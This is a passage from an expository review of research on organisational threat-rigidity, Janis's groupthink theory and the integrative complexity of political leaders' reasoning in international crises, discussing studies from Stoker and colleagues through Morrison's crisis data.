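Directive leadership rose by 0.043 on a scale from 1 to 6 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.075), after adjustment for managers' age, sex, education and other characteristics. The rise was about a sixteenth of the standard deviation, which was 0.685. A manager's score would rise by almost this much if one of five subordinates answered one point higher on one of the five questions. Stoker and colleagues also describe the effects as small.

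The paper compares the change with an average year-on-year increase of 0.014 between 2005 and 2014, but the gap between 2007 and 2009 is two years. At that average rate, managers' directiveness would rise by 0.028 over two ordinary years, about two-thirds of the estimated change. This calculation is a little unfair because the average includes the crisis years, but it shows how much the result depends on what would have happened without a crisis.

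No organization in the data can answer that question, because the crisis potentially affected all of them and left no unaffected group for comparison. The next best thing is to ask whether managers changed more where the crisis hit harder. Here the results are mixed:

- In manufacturing, which suffered badly from the collapse in world trade, the rise was larger by 0.086. Outside manufacturing it was only 0.020 and not statistically significant.
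- In finance there was no additional rise, although many banks came close to failing. Stoker and colleagues suggest that government rescues may have softened the threat.
- Countries with a sharper fall in economic growth showed no larger rise.

The overall rise was again 0.043 in the 114 organizations with data from both years, so a change in the sample of firms is less likely to explain it. The difference for manufacturing was no longer significant at the 5% level.

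Participative leadership changed by −0.008, which is not statistically different from zero. Stoker and colleagues count this as indirect support for threat-rigidity, since the crisis didn't make managers more participative. That seems too favorable to the theory. If control had fully constricted, managers should have asked for less input and shared less information, but their subordinates noticed no such change. The managers seem to have given more orders while consulting people about as much as before.

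The rise may have other explanations. Stoker and colleagues point out that firms may have cut managers during the crisis, leaving the remaining ones with more people to supervise, but they had no data to check this. Frightened employees might also have found the same supervision more oppressive than before.

The rise was no longer significant from 2010, by which time the fear of a second Great Depression had faded. This fits a response to threat better than a permanent change in management fashion, and it suggests that constriction of control can reverse once people feel safer. In Stoker and colleagues' performance data on 866 managers and their teams, increases in directive leadership were associated with declines in team performance. But managers may well tighten supervision because a team is doing badly.

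### Threats to a firm's resources and to its control

The type of threat probably matters as well as its size. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, separated the features of a threat that matter in the threat-rigidity hypothesis from those that matter in prospect theory, a theory of choice in which people facing losses take more risks. As Stoker and colleagues describe the results, a likely loss of resources led organizations to act externally, while a threat to their control over their own affairs led them to make internal changes, such as to reporting systems and responsibilities.

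Stoker and colleagues class the financial crisis as a control-reducing threat because it was unprecedented and unexpected. That is plausible, but almost any recession also makes a loss of money likely. Stoker and colleagues cite a study by Aghion and colleagues as evidence that the firms the crisis hit hardest became more decentralized, which is hard to reconcile with a general tightening of control. Unless researchers decide in advance whether an event threatens control or resources, they can use the distinction to explain either tightening or decentralization.

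Firms under threat can also become more inventive. Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, studied the whole carburettor industry over twenty years and found a "last gasp" of innovation when a new technology threatened to replace carburettors. Gilbert's research on newspapers found that a threat led them to spend more freely on a new business but made their established routines more rigid.

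### The state of the evidence on the two mechanisms

Evidence that threat restricts information comes from Gladstein and Reilly's simulation, Kamphuis's teams and, less directly, the electronics company. The findings are consistent, but the samples are small and the better results mostly come from people's impressions of their own work. On constriction of control, there is fair evidence that threatened leaders direct people more but little evidence that they listen less, and Driskell and Salas found that leaders in pairs listened more. A claim that a threatened organization "centralized" therefore needs to specify whether its leaders directed people more or listened to them less.

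The size of the effect is also unsettled. Kamphuis's leaders became more controlling by over one standard deviation, while the managers in 2009 became more directive by about a sixteenth of a standard deviation. People who think they may faint in the next half hour presumably feel a more vivid threat than a manager reading about failing banks, and studies with 26 teams tend to detect only large effects. The effect of a distant threat on a whole organization is probably closer to the smaller figure.

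The model's last step, in which people fall back on their best-learned response, has had the least direct testing. The closest result comes from Stoker and colleagues, who found that directive leadership rose more in countries whose people readily accept hierarchy. They argue that giving orders is the habitual way to manage in those countries. Acceptance of hierarchy is a reasonable proxy for habit, but it describes a country's culture and not what any particular manager had learned to do before 2008.

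Gaps like this help explain why DeBode and colleagues concluded in their 2025 review that the theory had developed little despite its popularity. They also complained that studies easily stray from its assumptions, as some of the tests above do. Staw and colleagues expected control to tighten when people blamed an outside source and thought they could win, but neither Driskell and Salas nor Stoker and colleagues measured those beliefs. A researcher who leaves those conditions out is testing the simpler claim that bad news makes organizations rigid, so a negative result is only weak evidence against the original model.

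Stoker and colleagues propose a stricter test, which would compare organizations struck by a natural disaster or a conflict with otherwise similar ones that were not.

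## Groupthink and the part that outside threat plays in it

The best-known explanation of why groups stop considering alternatives is groupthink, a search for agreement that displaces critical appraisal of those alternatives. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1971. He thought the main cause of groupthink was cohesion, by which he meant members' desire to stay in a pleasant or prestigious group. But all his cases involved an outside threat, as Staw and colleagues noticed, so threat may have caused some of the groupthink he attributed to cohesion.

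### Janis's causal chain

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, lay out the model as a sequence that begins with three kinds of antecedents, or starting conditions:

- Cohesion, which must be at least moderate. Janis considered it necessary but not sufficient.
- Structural faults. The group has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no tradition of methodical procedure, and its members have similar backgrounds and ideology.
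- A provocative situation. The group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Members' self-esteem may also be low because they have recently failed, the task seems too hard, or every option seems morally wrong.

These conditions make members seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms. Members believe that the group can't fail and that it is morally right. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who dissents, and mistake the resulting silence for unanimity. Some act as "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the rest.

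The symptoms lead to seven defects in decision making. The group considers too few alternatives and too few objectives. It doesn't re-examine the option it prefers or the ones it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its plan, and makes no backup plan. Janis thought such a group was unlikely to succeed, though it could by luck.

Janis believed from the start that group members agree with each other partly to relieve the stress of a hard decision. But according to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, he added high stress from external threats to his list of conditions that lead to groupthink only in 1982, after studying the Watergate cover-up. Cohesion remained the most important condition.

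### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy's advisers had discussed the plan for about three months and approved a version of it. Castro's forces killed or captured many of the exiles. Kennedy asked, "How could we have been so stupid?", according to HSTalks, a publisher of recorded lectures.

Janis found most of the steps in his account of groupthink in the decision to invade at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy's team was new, close-knit and confident. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked in the White House, objected to the plan in writing but said little in the meetings, which Janis counted as self-censorship. The president's brother Robert told Schlesinger to stop pressing his objections, which made him what Janis called a mindguard. The advisers also assumed that the exiles could retreat to the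 Escambray Mountains if the landing failed, although about 80 miles of swamp and jungle lay between the landing site and the mountains.

Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and concluded that the Bay of Pigs decision involved compliance, meaning that people agreed in public without being persuaded. Janis seems to have thought that members of such groups usually come to believe what they say. The difference matters because a leader can uncover silent doubts by asking for them in private, but only if members still have them.

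Declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs have since weakened Janis's reading. They suggest that the advisers' wish to preserve their cohesion mattered less than he thought, and that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences, particularly the risk of political losses and damage to his reputation. If so, franker meetings might not have changed his mind, because military objections would not have resolved whether cancelling the invasion would make him look weak.

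American Heritage's *The Lines of Control Have Been Cut* argues that the failure occurred because Kennedy replaced his predecessor's formal staff organization with a more spontaneous management style. Janis lists this kind of structural fault too, but a president can neglect procedure whether or not his advisers are a close group.

Neither account rules out a role for threat. The prospect of political humiliation was also a threat, though it came from voters and rivals at home rather than from Cuba. It's hard to tell from the outcome whether Kennedy responded to it rigidly or took a calculated risk that failed.

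### Does threat or cohesion start the process?

We can't tell from Janis's cases whether outside threat or group cohesion causes groupthink, because nearly all of them involved both. Janis contrasted the failures he studied with two successes, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The threat then was at least as serious as in any of the failures, so threat can't be sufficient for groupthink. Cohesion can't be sufficient either, because McCauley classed only six of the eight decisions he counted in Janis's cases as groupthink, though cohesive groups made all eight.

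It's also possible that threat makes a group cohesive and that cohesion then makes members seek agreement. Ivan Steiner suggested in 1982 that Janis might have the order wrong, and that cohesion could result from groupthink.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to study groups that have one condition without the other. A committee of strangers should narrow its search when threatened if threat is enough, and a group of friends with nothing to fear should do so if cohesion is enough. Researchers would also have to measure cohesion before and after the threat appears, to find out whether threat creates it.

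*Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992) came closest to this design. In its first experiment, 180 undergraduates in groups of three advised a factory where work kept piling up at an ageing worker's station. To create cohesion, the experimenters gave some groups a name to wear on tags and asked members to list what they had in common. The other groups wore no tags and listed their differences.

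The threat was to the groups' self-esteem. Threatened groups worked in front of a video camera, and the experimenters told them that tapes of badly functioning groups would be used for training on campus and in companies. The experimenters scored each group's solution from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scored 1, because none were available. Removing Joe from his station, the answer groups usually choose, scored 3, and rotating all the workers every hour scored 7. The table shows the average scores.

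| | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| High threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

The effect of threat depended on cohesion (*p* < .01). Threatened groups produced better solutions than unthreatened ones when cohesion was low, and worse solutions when it was high. This is evidence against the idea that threat alone starts groupthink, since the threatened groups with little cohesion had the best average of all. The results also fit poorly with a simple version of Janis's theory, because groups with neither threat nor cohesion did as badly as groups with both.

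The questionnaires complicate this result. Threatened students rated their groups as more cohesive (6.08 out of 7, against 5.71), which fits the idea that threat creates cohesion. But the tags and lists did not affect these ratings. In a second experiment with 72 students, the tags and lists did raise cohesion on two established scales, so the first experiment's ratings were probably too crude to detect their effect.

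Students reported feeling most threatened, on average, in the two conditions with the worst solutions (2.47 and 2.38, against 1.99 and 2.01), even though one of those conditions had no camera. Feeling threatened may have led to worse solutions, whatever caused the feeling. But the students gave their ratings after their discussions, and a discussion that had gone badly could have made them tense. The 2.38 average was also not significantly different from the other three.

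A third experiment makes that explanation less likely. All 41 groups received the tags and lists, and some of the threatened groups also received an excuse for doing badly. The excuse was background music, which the experimenters described as very distracting. They also put up a sign about the music so that anyone watching the tape would know about it. In an earlier trial with 40 groups, the music had made no difference to performance.

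Solution quality averaged 3.66 in unthreatened groups, 2.17 in threatened groups without an excuse, and 3.68 in threatened groups with one. The groups with an excuse produced good solutions even though their members felt about as threatened as members of the groups without one. On a scale from 5 to 35, felt threat averaged 15.4 with an excuse, 14.7 without one, and 11.2 in the unthreatened groups.

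Turner and colleagues conclude that groupthink is a group's effort to protect its good opinion of itself. They argue that members who fear failure create obstacles they can blame for it, and that members who already have an excuse don't need to. But the threatened groups without an excuse worked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 20 for unthreatened groups, so they don't seem to have lacked effort. They may have spent the extra time on looking competent rather than on Joe, but the experimenters didn't measure that.

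The experiments give little support to threat-rigidity either. Threat did not reduce the number of alternatives or objectives members said they considered, the facts they remembered or the further information they wanted. In both experiments, threatened members were, if anything, less likely to say they stopped searching once they had an acceptable answer, though neither difference reached the .05 level. Groups falling back on their dominant response should have moved Joe and scored 3, but the threatened cohesive groups averaged well under 3, so at least some of them chose something worse.

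### Stress, rivalry and real crises

Callaway, Marriott and Esser (1985), in *Effects of Dominance on Group Decision Making*, had earlier tested Janis's idea that agreement relieves stress. If he was right, people who find disagreement less stressful should have less need to agree. The researchers formed 28 groups of four students, some made up of people with highly dominant personalities, and asked them to rank items saved from a burning ship by their value for survival.

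The dominant groups were less anxious, took longer, and made better decisions. They also tended to voice more disagreement and more agreement. Instructions about how to reach a decision had little effect. These results fit the stress account, but people who like to argue might raise more options even when nobody is anxious, and the experimenters did not vary the threat. *Anxiety and defective decision making* builds on the same idea and recommends that groups acknowledge their anxiety openly so they can manage it.

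Rempel and Fisher found a different pattern from Turner's when they simulated conflict between groups of male students. Large increases in threat went with worse problem solving whether cohesion rose or stayed the same. High and rising cohesion also went with worse problem solving, however much the threat rose. Each therefore seemed harmful on its own. But Rempel and Fisher measured these changes rather than assigning them, so doing badly could have made a group feel more threatened. The type of threat also differed between the studies, since these students faced rivals competing for scarce resources and Turner's faced embarrassment.

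For *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, Choi and Kim (1999) asked 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations to describe a crisis from the past year that had involved threat, surprise and time pressure. The employees then rated their team's behaviour and how well it had resolved the crisis. To reduce the bias that arises when the same people rate both, Choi and Kim split each team in two and compared one half's ratings of behaviour with the other half's ratings of performance.

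The questionnaire covered six of Janis's eight symptoms, and they did not occur together. They formed two clusters:

- Pressure on dissenters, rationalization and self-censorship went with defective decision making (*r* = .44), but their link with worse performance was weak and not significant (*r* = −.19).
- Belief in the group's morality, unanimity and invulnerability went with *less* defective decision making (*r* = −.41) and with better performance (*r* = .47).

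Choi and Kim suggest that confidence and solidarity may help a team carry out its decisions, but they acknowledge that remembering a success may lead people to remember having been united and confident. The survey also didn't measure what Janis described. He wrote about an *illusion* of invulnerability, but the survey asked only whether members had been confident of producing good solutions, and a competent team could truthfully say yes. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against treating confidence as a symptom of groupthink than against Janis's claim that false confidence does harm.

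Performance correlated most strongly with external activities, meaning communication with people outside the team and use of their resources (*r* = .56). According to threat-rigidity theory, groups in a crisis turn inwards. The teams that looked outwards apparently did better, but every team in the survey had been through a crisis, so it can't show whether crises usually make teams turn inwards.

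### Three criticisms and the best replies

*Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, which introduces a collection of anniversary articles, notes that the contributors used the same evidence but expressed the full range of opinion on groupthink.

Aldag and Fuller object that early support for the theory came almost entirely from retrospective case studies. Janis mostly chose decisions that had ended in fiasco, and anyone who knows a plan failed can find an ignored warning in the records.

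The best reply comes from Philip Tetlock and colleagues, whose 1992 study Esser considers the most rigorous work on historical cases. They used a standard set of descriptions to compare ten decisions with ideal types of good and bad group process. Their results matched Janis's classification of his original seven cases. They did not find groupthink in President Ford's operation to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodia had seized, or in President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Both had disappointing outcomes, so groupthink is not just another word for failure. But they drew the descriptions from books and articles whose writers knew how each decision had turned out, so hindsight could still have affected the results.

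In the same study, structural faults strongly predicted agreement-seeking, but the two suspected causes, cohesion and a provocative situation, did not. However, almost all of the ten decisions involved some outside danger, and with so little variation, its effect would be hard to detect.

Laboratory studies have also given little support to cohesion's role in groupthink. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine of these studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They found signs of harm only in larger groups whose cohesion rested on members' liking for each other. Turner and colleagues reply that most experimenters never created the kind of cohesion Janis meant, since telling students that they are compatible doesn't make them think of themselves as a group. That is a fair defence of the theory, but there is still very little positive evidence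 for cohesion's role.

The historical cases have a similar problem with defining cohesion. Bertram Raven found that President Nixon's aides during Watergate often disliked each other but badly wanted to belong to his circle. Janis answered that the inner group of five had been close at the time that mattered. If cohesion can mean friendship, ambition or loyalty to a leader, a researcher will find some form of it in nearly any group that stays together.

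Another criticism, which the psychologist Robert Baron made in 2005, is that the symptoms also appear in ordinary groups. Matie Flowers had found something similar in a 1977 experiment. She trained some leaders to push their own solution and others to invite discussion. Groups with pushy leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, whether their members were friends or strangers.

Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022) quotes Janis as requiring "practically all the symptoms", along with the antecedents and the defects, before a case counts as groupthink. It also describes an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Only two received significant support, and seven results were significant in the opposite direction.

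Esser replies that groupthink is a syndrome, recognised by its overall pattern, and that some symptoms don't apply to every situation. For example, a group without an enemy has nobody to stereotype. That seems reasonable, but the parts of a syndrome should at least tend to occur together, and in Choi and Kim's teams they didn't. The six items Choi and Kim used had a combined reliability of .25, when researchers usually want at least .70. If groupthink is common in ordinary groups, it may not need unusual cohesion or an outside threat.

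### What survives, and how it differs from threat-rigidity

The best-supported part of Janis's theory concerns leaders and procedures. Esser found four laboratory studies in which leaders who were directive or had a strong need for power harmed discussion as expected, and a fifth with mixed results. Support for methodical procedures is more modest, but it also comes from outside the laboratory. The jury in the carmaker John DeLorean's drug-trafficking trial had five of the seven antecedents Janis listed but showed none of the symptoms of groupthink. The researchers who studied the trial mostly credited the jury's methodical way of working.

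None of this requires a threat, but a threat could still set it off. The tests in teams and firms provided fair evidence that threatened leaders give more orders, and Flowers's experiment suggests that discussion narrows when they do. Threat could therefore narrow a group's alternatives through the leader's behaviour, even if members' attention stayed as broad as before. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the threat, records what the leader does and counts the alternatives.

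In groupthink, members stop criticising because they want to agree or to protect their group's image, whereas threat-rigidity starts with danger. A person working alone can show threat-rigidity but not groupthink. Groupthink can occur without danger, as in what Paul 't Hart calls collective overoptimism, where a group sees a chance of great success and ignores the risks. His example is the Iran–Contra affair under President Reagan.

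The theories also predict different choices. Under threat-rigidity, a group should do what it has usually done, whereas in groupthink it should adopt whatever its leader or most influential members favour, which may be new and reckless. To tell the theories apart this way, a researcher has to know both the group's habits and its leader's wishes, and the two have to differ.

The two theories differ most clearly on groups that have just failed. Janis thought that recent failure and little hope of a better solution would make members cling more to agreement, whereas Staw and colleagues expected cohesion to fall in a group that blamed itself or foresaw defeat. The threatened students in Turner's experiment were close to this situation, since they risked looking incompetent, and they reported slightly more cohesion. But the experimenters didn't ask whom they would have blamed for failing.

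## How complex leaders' reasoning is during international crises

Researchers can avoid some of the hindsight in case studies of groupthink by scoring what leaders said or wrote at the time. Philip Tetlock did this in 1979 for several of the crises Janis had studied. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) reports that American presidents and secretaries of state made significantly simpler public statements in the crises Janis classed as groupthink than in the others.

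Tetlock scored texts for integrative complexity, meaning how many perspectives a text distinguishes and how far it connects them. This is probably the best available measure of narrowed thinking in people who would never take part in a psychology experiment. It covers only one part of threat-rigidity, because a low score suggests that a leader is considering few alternatives but doesn't show how many people share in the decision or whether the chosen policy is familiar.

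### How the scoring works

Differentiation means recognising more than one perspective on an issue, or more than one aspect of it, and treating at least two as legitimate. Integration means connecting them, for example by describing a trade-off, working out a compromise or explaining why reasonable people disagree. A text can differentiate without integrating, but not the reverse.

Scores run from 1 to 7. A text with neither feature scores 1, one that only differentiates perspectives scores 3, and one that also connects them scores 5. A 7 requires a general principle that explains how the connections work. Scorers give a 2, 4 or 6 when the next feature is implied but not spelled out.

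Here are three invented statements on whether a council should close a city centre to cars:

- Score 1: "The council must close the centre. Cars poison the air, and anyone who claims the shops need them is wrong."
- Score 3: "Closing the centre would give us cleaner air, which is a real benefit. It would also take customers from shops that are barely surviving. I would keep the roads open."
- Score 5: "Clean air and busy shops conflict at first, because drivers stop coming before the new buses run. Later they help each other, because more people walk past the shops when the air is clean. So we should close the centre one street at a time and start each bus route first."

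Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, illustrates a complexity score of 1 with a passage in favour of compulsory retirement at 65. The speaker admits that some people value the experience of the old but dismisses this as "clearly wrong", so mentioning an opposing view isn't enough to raise the score. The speaker who scores 5 also favours compulsory retirement, while the one who scores 3 opposes it. Any of them could change sides and keep the same score.

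Researchers usually score individual paragraphs. They choose at least five at random for each person and period, remove anything that might identify the source, and average the scores. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, explain that scorers work blind and qualify only after reaching 85% agreement, or a correlation of .85, with an expert. Phrases such as "on the other hand" can suggest a score of 3, but they are never enough to determine it. Averages between 1 and 2 are common, so a difference of a few tenths can be important.

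### Crises that ended in war and crises that did not

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, compared diplomatic messages from five crises. Two led to war, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950. The other three ended peacefully: the Agadir crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that led to war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

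The rise in complexity in 1962, when nuclear war was possible, is hard to reconcile with any theory in which a bigger threat simply produces more narrowing. But five crises are a small sample, and those of 1914 and 1962 differed in many other ways, including the weapons on each side and the speed of communication. The comparison between 1911 and 1914 is fairer because it involves many of the same governments.

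In *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977) scored the complexity of United Nations General Assembly speeches about the Middle East from twenty years between 1947 and 1976. This let them compare the same countries in calmer and more dangerous times. Israeli and Arab speeches became markedly simpler in the few months before major wars.

These studies don't show that threat caused the simplification, because one-sided thinking can also make a situation look more threatening. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, examined British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914. Each side increasingly exaggerated the desire for power when reporting the other's statements, and played it down when reporting its own. This increased the sense of threat. Winter contrasts this with American and Soviet newspapers in 1962.

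### Disruptive stress and the cognitive manager

Researchers have two main explanations for why the complexity of leaders' reasoning changes during a crisis. One is disruptive stress, the idea that severe or prolonged stress exhausts people until they can no longer weigh several considerations at once. The effect resembles the way fear narrows a person's attention, but it can build up over weeks. If this explanation is right, leaders' reasoning should become less complex as a crisis gets worse.

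Suedfeld proposed the other account, the cognitive manager model, in 1992. Complex thinking takes time, energy and attention, so good decision makers give each problem only as much of it as the problem's importance and difficulty deserve, given their other problems. A president might settle a minor fishing dispute with a simple rule and still reason elaborately about a nuclear threat on the same day. On this account, a grave crisis should at first make leaders' reasoning more complex.

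The Confederate general Robert E. Lee is one of the clearest examples of disruptive stress. Suedfeld and colleagues report that the complexity of his reasoning was generally high for most of his adult life, but fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania as his army lost men and supplies. It rose higher than ever immediately after he decided to surrender, and stayed high for the rest of his life. This quick recovery suggests that the war had suppressed his ability to reason in complex ways but had not destroyed it.

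Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, scored statements that Kennedy administration officials made before, during and after the 1962 crisis. The officials maintained moderate complexity even at the most dangerous moments. Their scores rose at first, as they recognised how important the problem was and weighed possible solutions, then fell as the options closed and no resolution appeared. The cognitive manager model predicts the rise, and disruptive stress can explain the fall. The hawks, who favoured early military action, showed no less complexity than the doves.

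President Kennedy and his brother Robert did not show the later decline in complexity. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, only the two brothers in the group knew of a secret agreement to withdraw American missiles from Turkey later in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. Suedfeld and colleagues take the brothers' steady scores as a sign that the two had not exhausted their mental resources. But the other advisers' scores may have fallen because they believed only an air strike and an invasion remained, and so had fewer options to compare, even if they were no more tired than the Kennedys.

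This might also explain why the two studies of the 1962 crisis differ. The 1977 study found that complexity rose towards the climax, while the 1995 study found that it rose and then fell. The 1977 study scored diplomatic messages, which presumably reflected the president's own thinking more than his advisers'.

By 2010 Suedfeld had combined the two accounts into a single curve. In it, the complexity of a person's reasoning rises when a problem with no simple solution appears, levels off, and falls if the problem becomes too severe and the person's resources run out. At that point a leader may look for a simple way to escape the strain, such as attacking the opponent. The theory is plausible but hard to refute, because it can explain a rise as good management and a fall as exhaustion. A proper test would require predicting the turning point in advance, or measuring leaders' fatigue from something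 other than their words, such as hours of sleep.

### Violent triggers and threats to a country's existence

The largest body of evidence comes from Bradford Morrison, a political psychologist at the University of British Columbia. His NSI slides, *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, describe 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 leaders of the United States, Britain and Russia or the Soviet Union. He scored them with AutoIC, a computer program that approximates human scoring, and had enough text to study 142 international crises between 1918 and 2019.

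The scores during crises ranged from 1.29 to 2.58, with a median of 1.93. The United States had the lowest score, in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, and Britain had the highest, when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. Morrison examined each crisis from each country's point of view, according to NSI's summary of his talk, *Cognitive Threat States of Key Actors and the Psychology of International Crises* (2023). The two sides' scores could differ greatly. In the Berlin deadline crisis of 1958, for example, the American score was among the lowest in the data and the Soviet score among the highest.

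Morrison then tested how complexity was related to the start of a crisis, the nature of the threat and the country's response. The table shows his main estimates.

| Relationship tested | Estimate | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Violent trigger and complexity during the crisis | −0.07 | .03 |
| Threat to existence or of grave damage, and complexity during the crisis | +0.11 | .01 |
| Complexity two months earlier and the start of a crisis | −1.07 | .010 |
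| Complexity during the crisis and severity of the country's response (1 to 4) | −0.81 | .04 |

The first two estimates are in points on the complexity scale, and both adjust for how complex each leader's language was over a lifetime. Leaders' reasoning was more complex when they faced a threat that could end their country's existence or gravely damage it. If threat simply made leaders rigid, their reasoning should have been simplest under these threats. The cognitive manager model predicts the increase in complexity, since no problem deserves more effort than threats this serious.

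Both effects are small. In the data, the crises with the most and least complex reasoning differed by 1.29 points, so an effect of 0.11 is less than a tenth of that gap. In a crisis that began with violence and also threatened a country's existence, the two effects would nearly cancel out, leaving a rise of 0.04 points.

Violence might lower complexity by forcing leaders to hurry. An attack often comes as a surprise and needs a quick response, while a grave threat may build up over months. Suedfeld and colleagues report that texts score lower when people produce them quickly or with little planning, and that spoken material tends to score lower than written. In one experiment described in the 2003 chapter, people writing paragraphs under time limits left out qualifications and alternatives and gave their dominant responses instead. This is close to the process Staw and his co-authors described,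 but the cause was a shortage of time rather than danger.

Grave threats could make leaders' reasoning more complex by creating a conflict between values. Tetlock has found that people reason in more complex ways when an issue brings two values they hold about equally strongly into conflict. A leader facing a possible nuclear war wants both to resist the adversary and to keep the population alive, and no policy fully achieves both. If this explains Morrison's result, danger to a country's existence will raise complexity only when every possible response would sacrifice something else very important. It might not raise complexity when a country has been invaded and has no choice but to fight.

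The result is also compatible with some weaker versions of threat-rigidity. In this analysis, Morrison compared crises only with one another, so leaders might still be more rigid in every crisis than in periods without one, but less so in the gravest crises. Leaders who fear their country's destruction may also doubt that they can win, though Morrison's data don't show whether they did. If they did, the 1981 model wouldn't clearly predict more rigidity.

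He also found that complexity was already low two months before a crisis, so the crisis can't have caused that low complexity. The estimate of −1.07 is presumably a change in log odds per point, since the outcome is whether a crisis begins. If so, a leader who scored 0.2 points lower would have about 24% higher odds of a crisis. Simple reasoning may help to cause crises, or tension may rise before the event that officially begins one. Suedfeld and colleagues cite a similar result by Raphael, in which American and Soviet leaders became less complex in the months before two major Berlin crises and more complex as the crises went on.

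Leaders with lower complexity scores during a crisis also tended to respond more forcefully, but the relationship was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for violent triggers and the gravity of the threat. An armed attack may produce both blunt language and an armed response without the language influencing the response.

Morrison's 2024 doctoral thesis, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, tests two opposing hypotheses. One is that leaders who reason in more complex ways are better at solving coordination problems with an adversary, so they avoid fighting. The other is that leaders who reason more simply seem more determined, so adversaries leave them alone. Using two datasets on international confrontations, Morrison found that lower complexity went with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, which supports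 the first hypothesis. He found no significant relationship between complexity and whether a country started the violence or how well it did in the end.

### Other reasons for a low score

Computer and human scores can differ greatly. When Suedfeld compared trained scorers with another program, Profiler Plus, their scores had a correlation of only about .13. The correlation was .30 for simple passages and practically zero for complex ones. Profiler Plus looks for words such as "possibly" and "absolutely", and it can't detect whether a speaker connects two ideas.

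This result doesn't discredit AutoIC, which has a separate vocabulary for integration and agrees with human scorers much better, with correlations of about .46 for single paragraphs and .82 for whole documents. The document figure probably applies better to Morrison's work, because he averages many paragraphs. But his effects of 0.07 and 0.11 are small enough that a slight change in vocabulary could produce them. Speeches about nuclear weapons may contain more of the phrases that the program counts as complex. Trained scorers could check this by scoring a sample of texts from the gravest crises and from the most violent ones.

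Leaders also choose their words for effect. A president may reason carefully in private and then speak bluntly to convince an opponent that he won't back down. Guttieri and colleagues found that American officials' private statements in 1962 were significantly more complex than their public ones, so the public statements alone would have made them look more rigid than they were. The wider evidence is mixed. Suedfeld and colleagues list one other study that found the difference expected if leaders choose their words for effect, and three that did not. They add that even private notes may be written for an audience, because eminent people expect historians to read them.

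But some of the evidence is hard to explain as people simplifying their language for effect. University students' reasoning became less complex when experimenters exposed them to stressful noise. Novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association wrote more simply during periods of great social stress, even on unrelated subjects. Leaders planning a surprise attack have good reason to sound thoughtful and open to compromise, yet their statements became less complex before the attack.

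Leaders may also stop discussing alternatives because they have already made up their minds. In research on surprise attacks, the attackers' complexity fell before the attack, but the victims' did not. Stress could explain this, since an attacker might be under more stress than a victim who doesn't know what is coming, but the attacker has also chosen a policy. The kind of policy a leader defends can also affect the complexity score. Israeli prime ministers used more complex arguments when they asked parliament to support conciliation than when they asked it to support a tougher line. Some of the difference in complexity between crises that led to war and those that did not may therefore arise because compromise takes more explaining.

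Timing can help separate these explanations. Suedfeld describes a study of 1,255 paragraphs by Mikheil Saakashvili, Georgia's president during its 2008 war with Russia. The complexity of his reasoning fell that spring, after Russia shot down a Georgian drone, rose during negotiations, and fell again when the war began in August. The first fall came months before the war, so it's hard to attribute to a final decision to fight. But he may have settled on a hard line in the spring and later reconsidered. A stronger test would use cabinet records to date the decision and check whether complexity fell before or after it.

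Even a genuine fall in complexity isn't necessarily a mistake. Complex reasoning takes time, and *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers* (Tetlock, Peterson and Berry, 1993) cites evidence that complex thinkers tend to put off hard decisions and leave them to others. They are also more likely to let irrelevant information weaken a sound prediction. With a stubborn opponent, a plain refusal may work better than a carefully balanced offer.

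Britain's complexity scores in the Rhineland and Munich crises with Nazi Germany were among the highest in Morrison's data. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain tried to combine deterrence with reassurance about Germany's legitimate concerns, while Winston Churchill took the much simpler view that Germany was a gangster state that understood only force. *Integrative Complexity and British Decisions during the Munich and Polish Crises* (1994), a study by Walker and Watson of ten episodes in 1938 and 1939, found that complexity increased as British leaders moved from groupthink towards hearing advocates of several policies. Hearing them was presumably a better way to make decisions, but Hitler, whose reasoning was much simpler, had outmanoeuvred Chamberlain at Munich.

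## Challenge and threat as two appraisals of the same demand

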